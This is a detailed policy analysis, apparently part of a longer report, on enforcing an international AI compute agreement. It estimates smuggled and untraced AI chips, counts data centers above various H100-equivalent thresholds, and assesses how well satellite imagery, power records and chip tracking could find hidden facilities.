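| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, chips | – | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| Both years, H100e | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips over the two years is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's by chip count and 47% higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes more of the slower H100s. All the ranges overlap widely, and CNAS's range for 2024 alone is 17,000 to 772,000 chips.

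The three estimates are about the same size, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's market model uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and volumes.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e implied by the largest alleged case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, and this comparison covers only Malaysia, but the gap makes a total far below 290,000 H100e harder to believe.

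### The split by country

Inspectors would need to know where chips are, which the owner's nationality doesn't tell them. The best public source for this is a database of chip imports that Epoch AI released in October 2026, which combines customs records with estimates of China's domestic production. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs records work well for this because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most chips have to cross a border, as 何 (2026) explains in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. In the first half of 2026, the American share was higher, at 78%.

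In the ownership data, China holds only about 5% of the stock. Smuggled chips probably explain most of the difference, because the ownership total for China excludes them, while Chinese customs seem to record at least some. Adding the central smuggling estimate raises China's holdings from 1.1 to 1.8 million H100e, or about 9% of the stock (7 to 13% across the range of smuggling estimates). The two databases also cover different periods, and the ownership data include only Huawei among Chinese chipmakers. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as current US rules generally allow.

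何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. It has a tenth of the computing power, so the average AI chip in China has roughly half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere. A monitoring body that had to check individual chips would do nearly a fifth of its work there.

The American figures differ in the other direction. Seven American companies own 78% of the world stock, but only 72% of it went to the United States. If the two databases were strictly comparable, at least 6% of the stock, or 1.2 million H100e, would be American-owned but located in other countries. Under a treaty that makes each government declare the chips on its territory, the host countries would have to declare those chips.

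Legal trade could soon change China's share. In January 2026 the US government began allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips. An H200 counts as one H100e, so a million would almost double China's recorded holdings at the end of 2025. Many of these chips may already have been in transit for some time. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports.

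### Untraced in public, known in private

Koopmanschap and Barten use the million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound rests on public data, and a seller or government may know about chips that outsiders can't trace.

Nvidia knows far more about who holds its chips than it publishes. According to its annual report, it estimates sales to indirect customers from purchase orders and internal sales data. On that basis, it estimated that 76% of the data center revenue it earned through Taiwanese companies came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Press reports on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, compared imports of at least 136,000 GPUs with the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia had catalogued at the company's sites. An outside researcher could not have counted those 86,000, but even with Nvidia's access, about 50,000 GPUs had no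 confirmed location.

Governments have further sources of information. In an interview with Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the US export control office uses licence applications, trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and checks on buyers abroad. Governments can also ask other countries to collect more. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade minister said the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received. China's government presumably knows a good deal about chips inside China, including many that American officials would like to find.

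The number of chips hidden from every government is probably well below a million H100e, though nobody has published an estimate. Feldgoise cautions that the known smuggling cases set only a minimum. If half of all smuggling stays hidden, the true volume is twice what has been detected, and if 90% does, it is ten times as much. A treaty body would also start without most of what companies and governments know. It would see only what they agreed to share, and a government hiding chips would have the least reason to share.

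### What a million H100e could fill

A million H100e would fill 100 facilities of 10,000 H100e each, and the 1.9 million at the top of the range above would fill 190. The smuggled chips alone would fill 66 at the central estimate, and between 29 and 160 across the published range. At the 16-bit rate and 40% utilisation, one such facility would take about three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

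The untraced capacity is much more likely to be spread across small clusters than hidden in a single cluster of a million H100e. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 510,000 H100e in March 2026 and 590 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment, by Epoch AI's estimate. A million H100e would need nearly twice that power, more than a gigawatt. One seller in China told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. If all the untraced capacity were in clusters of 250 H100e, there would be 4,000 clusters, each above the 16 H100e threshold at which the MIRI draft requires monitoring.

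All these counts depend on a remainder of one million missing H100e, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The likely range for the whole stock, 16 to 26 million H100e, is ten times as wide as that remainder. Even the range for Google's TPUs, 3.1 to 4.5 million, is wider than the remainder.

The error in total production matters less than this comparison suggests, because Epoch AI assigns most Nvidia chips as percentages of the total. If the total is too high, the traced and untraced counts are both too high. Scaled in proportion, an untraced count of 1 million would become 0.8 million if the total stock were 16 million, and 1.3 million if it were 26 million.

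Errors in the percentages matter more. One percentage point of Nvidia's sales is about 136,000 H100e. If the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's chips were 67% instead of the estimated 60%, nearly a million H100e would move from "other" to known owners. If it were 53%, the untraced remainder would roughly double. Nvidia's own statements don't settle the question, because the company gives rounded figures, such as "approximately 50%", for groups of customers, and Epoch AI had to infer who was in each group.

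An enforcer therefore can't use this subtraction to tell whether anyone is hiding chips.

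## How many facilities lie above each compute threshold?

At the end of November 2026, roughly 50 to 110 AI facilities probably held more than 100,000 H100e each, and a few hundred held more than 10,000. Nobody has surveyed smaller facilities, so their numbers can only be estimated broadly. At 16 H100e, where the MIRI draft starts to require monitoring, the estimate is from about 10,000 to more than 100,000 facilities.

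*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates how many data centers of all kinds exist, most of which contain no AI chips. The table compares its figures with a count of known AI sites, a rough estimate for all AI facilities, and the highest number of facilities that the chip stock would allow. Nobody has published estimates for AI facilities at all five levels, so the rough estimates come from simple arithmetic using the evidence described below.

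| Threshold (H100e) | Known AI sites, June 2026 | Data centers of all kinds, 2023 | AI facilities, late 2026 | Ceiling with 20 million H100e | Ceiling with 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25 (count) | 110–225 (estimate) | 50–110 (rough estimate) | 200 (bound) | 500 (bound) |
| 10,000 | 39 (count) | 335–1,325 (estimate) | 250–700 (rough estimate) | 2,000 (bound) | 5,000 (bound) |
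| 1,000 | 39 or more (bound) | 335–30,000 (bound) | 400–2,000 (rough estimate) | 20,000 (bound) | 50,000 (bound) |
| 100 | 39 or more (bound) | 10,000–30,000 (estimate) | 2,000–15,000 (rough estimate) | 200,000 (bound) | 500,000 (bound) |
| 16 | 39 or more (bound) | over 10,000 (bound) | 10,000–110,000 (rough estimate) | 1.25 million (bound) | 3.1 million (bound) |

### The known sites

The best list of large AI sites is Epoch AI's database of AI data centers. It started in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 2.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By mid-September 2026 it had 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In late November it listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads.

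On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated its list's coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The 15% share that Koopmanschap and Barten use matches the list's coverage at launch.

The list has grown largely because researchers found sites that were already running, so its growth is a poor guide to how fast companies build. Later data show that at least 26 sites were above 10,000 H100e in early November 2025, twice as many as the database contained that week.

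On 11 June 2026, Epoch AI published figures for 56 sites. Seventeen had no AI chips running yet, 14 held between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, and 25 held more than 100,000. Those 25 held about 6.8 million H100e, almost 90% of the 7.7 million on the list.

Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China, probably doesn't belong among the 25. The June figures put it at about 130,000 H100e. By September the estimate had fallen to 32,000, according to a copy of the database published by Globaia, which lists the chips as Nvidia's slow H20s. The site's power capacity had not changed.

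The number of known sites above 100,000 H100e has roughly doubled since June. Excluding Zhangbei, 30 sites on the June list were due to be above that level by the end of November, and Epoch AI has since added about 43 sites. If half of those are that large, the total is about 50. Some projects are late, however. A data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to reach 990,000 H100e in mid-November, but the third-largest site in the world had only 818,000 later that month.

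The count of 39 at the 10,000 level is incomplete. The smallest of the 39 had about 32,000 H100e, and in September only one listed site had a planned final size between 10,000 and 30,000 H100e. More sites of that size surely exist, since a single order of 4,000 to 12,000 Blackwell chips would fill one. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could be missing, and that together they could have significant capacity.

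### From satellite images to H100e

Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases, and sometimes by searching satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

Estimating a site's capacity then takes three steps. Researchers first count the cooling units outside the buildings and estimate what each can handle from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. They derived this relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Then they convert cooling into power:

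IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. The last step is to divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment, and convert the resulting number of chips into H100e.

At a Google site in Omaha, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and the water flow in the building's permit implies about 212 megawatts. Permits also list backup generators. Companies often install enough of them to run the whole site, so their capacity can indicate how much power the site uses, although this is becoming less reliable at the largest sites. For OpenAI's Abilene campus, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on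 147.

The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated a building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of chips. Overall, Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

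An error of that size affects the top row of the table. In June, six sites were estimated at 110,000 to 140,000 H100e and five at 79,000 to 89,000. The count of 25 would fall to about 19 if every estimate were too high by a factor of 1.4, and rise to 30 if every estimate were too low by the same factor. The count at 10,000 H100e wouldn't change in either case.

Which chips a site has is often the larger uncertainty. When Epoch AI doesn't know, it assumes they are the models the owner was buying one quarter earlier. The next table shows how much that choice matters.

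| Site | Main chip | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW | MW for 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 | 53 |
| xAI, Atlanta | Nvidia H100 | 17 | 11,500 | 660 | 15 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | 13 |
| CoreWeave, Dalton | Nvidia B300 | 28 | 32,000 | 1,150 | 9 |
| CoreWeave, Norway | Nvidia B200 | 42 | 51,000 | 1,210 | 8 |

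The Zhangbei and Dalton sites have the same computing capacity, but Zhangbei needs six times as much power. An inspector who knew only that a building needed 50 megawatts could not tell whether it held 10,000 H100e or 60,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten allow 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100e, which is too low for actual H100s. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment and then 20 to 40% for cooling and losses, for a total of 17 to 20 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. The same steps give 10 to 12 megawatts for 10,000 H100e of Blackwell chips, so the 10-megawatt figure fits new sites better than the older ones it is used to describe.

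### Clusters and projects on other lists

Before the satellite work, Epoch AI kept a list of GPU clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes 500 such clusters from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* estimates that the list covered 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. Epoch AI has since replaced the list with the data center database.

According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation*, researchers compiled the list by searching the web for terms such as "GPU cluster" and using a language model to pick out the systems mentioned in the articles. They added entries from supercomputer rankings and GPU rental marketplaces, then looked up each system by hand. The list covers an estimated 20 to 37% of all H100s but only 12% of the older A100s.

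There are fewer working facilities than the 500 entries in Epoch AI's records, which include planned systems, such as a rumoured Meta campus marked as unlikely, and list phases of one site separately, such as the second and third phases at Abilene. As a rough estimate, if 500 clusters make up 10 to 20% of the total and the rest are about the same size, there would have been 2,500 to 5,000 clusters in early 2025. The missing ones are probably smaller on average, which would make the number higher.

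*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The search covered 193 countries and ended in the third quarter of 2024. It used an AI search tool, followed by manual searches where the tool found nothing clear. Most of the projects don't disclose how many GPUs they have, so the list can't fill a row of the table. It also mixes finished and planned projects, counts buildings announced together as one project, and has gaps in China.

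Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the total investment. American companies run only 18% of the projects but 48% by value. The few large projects abroad are therefore often run by companies that the US government can reach, but a monitoring body would first have to find out who runs many of the smaller ones.

### Data centers of every kind

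Pilz and Heim's figures are a useful check because most large AI clusters are in data centers, but the figures date from July 2023 and don't separate AI sites from the rest. Pilz and Heim estimated that about 140 data centers had more than 100 megawatts, with a 70% confidence interval of 110 to 225, by adding up the sites that large technology companies reported and comparing the result with the industry's total power use. They estimated that about 400 more had between 10 and 100 megawatts, with an interval of 225 to 1,100. Adding the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds gives the range of 335 to 1,325 in the table.

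The estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts is weaker. Pilz and Heim compared three commercial sources, two of which cover only shared data centers, where several companies rent space for their own hardware. If shared sites make up 40% of the total, as they assumed, one source implies about 5,500 data centers worldwide and another about 21,000. Pilz and Heim expected all three sources to miss many small company-owned sites and many sites in China.

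The 1,000 H100e row, which corresponds to about 1 megawatt, has no estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centers above that size between 1,325 and 30,000. Their lower limit should be 335, because 1,325 is the top of the range for data centers above 10 megawatts. If the number of data centers rises by the same factor at each step down in size, about 3,000 were above 1 megawatt in 2023.

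DC Hub's *Data Center Facilities Directory*, a commercial listing, has a newer total of 18,121 entries, which falls inside the old range. The number of working data centers listed is lower because the directory includes planned sites such as Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, which had no AI chips running in June.

These totals would greatly overstate an AI inspector's workload at most levels. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI. At the highest level, however, the 2023 figures are too low because they are out of date. Most sites on Epoch AI's list opened in 2024 or later, so most of the roughly 50 known AI sites above 100,000 H100e are additional to the 140 data centers that Pilz and Heim estimated.

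At the lowest thresholds, the number of facilities could exceed the number of data centers, because two or three servers fit in an office or laboratory that wouldn't be listed in a directory of data centers.

### The ceiling

The world's chip stock sets a firm upper limit on the number of facilities above any threshold. If the stock is *S* H100e, fewer than *S* ÷ *T* facilities can each hold more than *T* H100e. With the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, at most 200 facilities could exceed 100,000 H100e, and at most 1.25 million could exceed 16. With about 50 million, the projection for the end of 2026, the limits are 500 and 3.1 million.

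The real number could reach the ceiling only if every chip were running in a facility just above the threshold. It is lower in practice because large sites hold far more chips than the threshold requires. SpaceX's Colossus 2 counts as one facility, but its 1.475 million H100e would be enough for 14 sites of 100,000 or 147 sites of 10,000. The five largest sites together hold 4.85 million H100e, about a tenth of the stock.

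The exact relation is:

number of facilities above *T* = stock × share held in such facilities ÷ their average size

In June, the 39 running sites had 7.7 million H100e, enough for 770 facilities of 10,000 H100e each. The actual number was 20 times lower because the average site had almost 200,000 H100e. The gap was smaller at the 100,000 threshold, where the 25 sites averaged about 270,000 H100e and had enough combined capacity for 68 sites of exactly 100,000.

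Ownership data tighten the limit further. If the five hyperscalers still hold the 71% of the stock that Epoch AI reports for the end of 2025, everyone else has about 14.5 million H100e. They could have at most 1,450 facilities above 10,000 H100e, or about 900,000 above 16 H100e. These figures assume that companies such as CoreWeave and SpaceX split their chips among as many facilities above each threshold as possible, which they plainly don't.

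The ceiling also covers chips in storage, which a site list does not. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong were all in one warehouse, that warehouse would be far above every threshold in the table, even though none of the chips were running.

### Estimating the missing facilities

The listed sites had about 17 million H100e in late November, judging by their 15.7 gigawatts and a typical 1,050 to 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If that is 46% of the installed total, about 37 million H100e were running worldwide, 20 million of them at unlisted sites. Chip designers had probably shipped close to 37 million H100e by late summer, which fits a delay of about three months between sale and installation.

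About 50 known sites are above 100,000 H100e. If the unlisted capacity had the same mix of sizes, the world total would be about 110, but the unlisted sites are probably smaller. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of Epoch AI's notes on its June figures, says that few sites larger than the known ones are likely to be missing. The unlisted capacity could fill at most another 200 sites of 100,000 H100e, so the total could be above 250 only if Epoch AI has seriously overestimated its coverage. At the low end of Epoch AI's coverage range, 30%, the unlisted capacity would be twice as large.

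For the 10,000 row, suppose that 5 million of the unlisted H100e are in clusters too small to count. The other 15 million would fill 150 sites averaging 100,000 H100e each, or 600 sites averaging 25,000. Adding the about 80 listed sites that are probably running gives a total of roughly 250 to 700 sites.

The three lowest rows depend almost entirely on how much of the stock is in small clusters. About 22% of it was outside the seven large American owners at the end of 2025, but some of that was in large sites in China and Malaysia. A reasonable guess is that 10% of a stock of 50 million, or 5 million H100e, is in clusters below 10,000 H100e. Split evenly among three size ranges, it would give:

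| Cluster size (H100e) | Capacity (H100e) | Assumed average size (H100e) | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–10,000 | 1.7 million | 2,500 | about 670 |
| 100–1,000 | 1.7 million | 250 | about 6,700 |
| 16–100 | 1.7 million | 35 | about 48,000 |

The number of clusters in each range is proportional to the share of the stock assumed to be in small clusters. A share of 2% would give a fifth as many clusters, and 20% would give twice as many. Adding up the counts from the largest range down gives the estimates in the main table.

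The true numbers could easily fall outside these ranges, especially at 16 H100e, because the even split is also a guess. The 2,500 to 5,000 clusters implied by the older Epoch AI list only loosely fit the estimate for 100 H100e, because nobody knows how small the missing clusters are. Sales records showing how many customers bought between two and ten servers would be a much better basis for the estimates, and Nvidia and the server makers presumably have many of them.

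### What counts as one facility

All the counts of known sites treat a campus as one facility. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, that share a hardware owner or operator, even if no network connects them. Its older cluster list allowed no significant physical separation between buildings.

Counting each building as a facility, rather than each site, could raise or lower the total. Abilene had 1.02 million H100e in late November and, judging from its power, about eight buildings with nearly 130,000 H100e each. At a threshold of 100,000 H100e, it would count as about eight facilities instead of one. Zhangbei has six buildings with about 5,300 H100e each, so at a threshold of 10,000 it would go from one facility to none. A treaty with a per-building threshold would give owners a reason to construct more, smaller buildings.

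A network definition instead merges distant sites. Google ran 13 of the 39 sites in the June figures, and Scher and Thiergart note that it trained early Gemini models across several data centers. If Google's sites counted as one facility because of the links between them, the total would fall from 39 to 27, but inspectors would still have to visit all 13 sites.

Networked data centers can also do the work of a single larger facility. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, which together could match one site with 100,000. None of the 20 would appear in the top two rows of the table. Even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30%, a government that wanted to break the agreement could afford it. They therefore think that inspecting only the world's 50 largest data centers, which would suffice if everything went well, probably won't be enough.

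Rented capacity also complicates the count because the owner, operator and user may be three different companies. In June, Anthropic used at least part of six running sites that belonged to three owners, and two of those sites had other users. Counting by user would combine the six sites into one Anthropic facility, but the two shared sites would also be counted under their other users. *S* ÷ *T* would then no longer be an upper limit, because the same chips could count towards several users' totals.

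A single building in a shared data center may contain many separate clusters. xAI's cluster in Atlanta, with 11,500 H100e, shares a building with other tenants, so the building's cooling is a poor guide to xAI's share. Pilz and Heim estimate that shared sites host 30 to 50% of all data center hardware, though their impression was that large AI clusters are mostly in company-owned data centers. Under the MIRI draft's same-place rule, several unrelated tenants with eight chips each could come under monitoring.

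Scher and Thiergart would avoid much of this difficulty by tracking chips first and data centers second. A chip is in only one building at a time, so a register of chips and their locations could produce a count by building, campus, network or owner, whichever the treaty required.

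## How small a facility can be found from outside?

A monitor can probably recognise most AI facilities from outside if they draw more than about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with 10,000 H100e. A facility with 1,000 H100e looks much like a hotel or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

This limit affects the count because a monitoring body has to check every building that might hold a covered cluster, including those that turn out not to. Above 10 megawatts, the candidates are mostly heavy industry and data centers, of which there were roughly 335 to 1,325 in 2023. Below that, they also include ordinary commercial buildings, of which the United States alone has millions.

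### Outward signs at three sizes

The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. The percentages come from a 2018 US government survey of commercial buildings.

| Size (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with that kind of equipment | Others with a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
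| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% | Mid-size businesses |

Cooling is the best clue because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. A building of about 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 H100e and would give off 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre. Removing that much heat takes tall rows of cooling towers on the ground or a large chiller plant, which is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Equipment that large is unusual beside such a small building.

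At 1,000 H100e, a facility no longer needs cooling towers. The equipment makers Vertiv and Schneider Electric publish designs for 1-megawatt sites that use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad. Each chiller removes very roughly a megawatt of heat, so a site might need only one or two. For 100 H100e, Vertiv sells the whole facility as a 12-metre container with outdoor condensers that look like those on an ordinary shop.

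The building statistics support the 10,000 H100e limit less firmly than they seem to. About 3% of the smaller buildings have cooling towers and 3% of all buildings have central chillers, so having either is about equally rare. The larger site stands out only because its cooling plant is so big for its building, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't count how many other buildings have a plant that large.

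By their figures, a country with a million commercial buildings and the American mix of equipment would have 430,000 buildings with the same kind of cooling as a 100 H100e facility. If analysts could rule out 99% of those from images, inspectors would still have to visit 4,300.

Power records have the same problem. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while demand at most commercial buildings rises and falls with the working day. An electricity company will notice a steady 10-megawatt customer, but that customer could be a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI facility. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

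A monitor also needs the electricity companies' cooperation to see these records. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data fairly readily because it is less sensitive than other intelligence. Combining the records with images would narrow the search more than either alone, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power.

Sites with hundreds of thousands of chips are much easier to find. They use as much power as a small city, and public satellite images already show the transmission lines that serve smelters and desalination plants of that size, as Scher and colleagues point out. The United Nations brief is referring to large-scale development of this kind when it calls compute "detectable".

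*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) goes beyond looking for large loads and suggests converting the energy that reaches a data center into an approximate number of FLOP. That works only if the monitor already knows the site and its chips, because two sites with the same power can differ sixfold in computing capacity.

### A limit in megawatts

These signs all depend on power and heat, so the detection limit is about 10 megawatts, regardless of how much computing the chips inside can do. Ten megawatts can run roughly 5,000 to 8,300 actual H100s, depending on how much power goes to cooling and losses. Newer chips provide much more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* shows 20,000 H100e on 16 megawatts of computing equipment at the Lake Mariner site, or 12,500 H100e per 10 megawatts.

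The amount of computing that fits below the limit will keep growing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page in the same database, lists 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts in September 2026 and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. That would raise the site's average from about 8,400 to 23,000 H100e per 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per watt. If that rate holds, a facility with 10,000 H100e will need 1 megawatt instead of 10 after about five years. A treaty that kept its threshold at 10,000 H100e would then lose most of the outward signs it relied on.

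### Two tests of automated recognition

The 10-megawatt figure rests mainly on one small experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every one below. The four it missed had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and one of the two smallest was a university cluster.

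Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many facilities above 10 megawatts the sample contained, or how often the program misclassified other buildings as data centers. The sample also had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses are weak evidence that smaller sites are undetectable, because a program that detected half of such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

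A larger test, *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026), compared how well seven AI models could tell apart types of infrastructure, such as airports, power plants and data centers, in 18,756 free satellite images. Each pixel covered 10 by 10 metres. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6% for data centers. F1 combines the share of data centers that the model recognises with the share of its "data center" answers that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the model would miss about 22% of data centers, and about 22% of its "data center" answers would be wrong.

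That is a decent result for such coarse images. A 2,000-square-metre building covers only 20 pixels, and a 12-metre container covers less than a third of one. But the task was much easier than a search. Each image was centred on a piece of infrastructure, and the model only had to choose its type from a list that didn't include hotels or warehouses.

Anyone searching a whole country would have to reject those buildings too, and even a low error rate would create a lot of work. A program that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings would raise 10,000 false alarms in a country with a million of them. If the country also had 20 undeclared facilities and the program found them all, only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

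### Finding a site and checking a site

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that finding even a hyperscale data center (at least 50 to 100 megawatts) without already knowing its location "may not be feasible", because designs vary so much between companies and countries. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, can pick out substations, cooling towers and rows of backup generators at a resolution of 50 centimetres, but the small fans on air-cooled chillers usually require a resolution finer than 30 centimetres.

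This seems to contradict Koopmanschap and Barten, who write that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts. The findings probably differ because Clymer's program judged images of sites already selected, whereas a monitor searching a country must first decide where to look. Epoch AI gets most of its leads from news and existing databases, and warns that some data centers are too obscure to appear in either, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

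The Federation of American Scientists also calls automated detection mostly conceptual, partly because it would need a great many training images. It may need fewer than the Federation suggests. When Guthrie and colleagues gave their best model only 30% of the training images, its average score across all types of infrastructure fell by 9%. Telling data centers apart from other industrial buildings, which the Federation also mentions, looks like the harder problem.

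Images are much better for checking known sites than for finding new ones. In April 2025 the data center company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Images from earlier that month showed that builders hadn't finished the foundations. Photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, although the company had permits for only 15. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images in this way, to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

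Cost is another reason to start from a list of suspect places. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing a country of a million square kilometres once would cost at least $15 million, and far more at high resolution. Infrared images might help by showing waste heat, and a satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026 can take them at 3.5-metre resolution. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images, including infrared ones, especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

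### Which part of enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten give each of their three enforcement tasks, which they call sub-problems, a test of success:

- **Preventing escape from the control regime** succeeds if no monitored facility breaks the agreement.
- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition** succeeds if all new chips that could contribute to a violation go into monitored facilities.
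- **Detecting hidden capacity** succeeds if no facility above the threshold remains unknown.

They conclude that as the threshold falls, detecting hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. Inspectors can watch individual chips in a monitored facility, and if that isn't enough, they can cut the power. New chips come from a few suppliers. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so governments could halt production if they couldn't track it. Cutting power and halting production work for small clusters as well as large ones, although a lower threshold makes enforcement more expensive.

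A monitor looking for unknown chips has no comparable last resort. Smaller facilities are harder to find because their cooling and power use are less distinctive and they employ fewer people who might talk. Tracking new chips would at least limit the problem to chips sold before tracking began, so each year of delay adds to the number of chips a monitor will later have to find.

Existing proposals focus more on controlling monitored facilities than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include satellite surveillance. They classify none of the measures in the plans by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre as detection.

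Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that their limit of 10,000 H100e depends on a single open analysis, Clymer's. That analysis shows that a facility of that size can be detected, but not how small a facility a more determined search could find. The limit assumes that nobody is deliberately hiding the facility. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out.

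### Tracking chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that a treaty should concentrate on chips. Their main worry is training split across many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. They estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to serve as a warning sign. Clymer's sample had no facilities around that size, so his results can't show whether they are right about the power draw.

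They also argue that a rule about buildings would cover mostly the wrong sites. If countries had to declare every data center above 5 megawatts, the list would run to hundreds or thousands of sites, most of them without AI chips. Some would run classified government networks, which few governments would open to foreign inspectors. Inspectors who did get in would still have to look for AI chips. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

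Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data center construction, and think that watching buildings may be enough for domestic regulation. Another reason an international treaty would need both chip tracking and construction monitoring is that a register starting with newly made chips wouldn't show where the ones sold earlier are, and one to two million H100e already have no publicly known owner.

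Despite their doubts about detection, Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies, which have sources that open research lacks, may be able to find smaller facilities than public studies suggest. Whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody records depend much less on a building's appearance, and Baker and colleagues expect them to remain effective even if developers spread training over relatively small clusters. Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions are less useful in a search because someone has to place them near a building already under suspicion.

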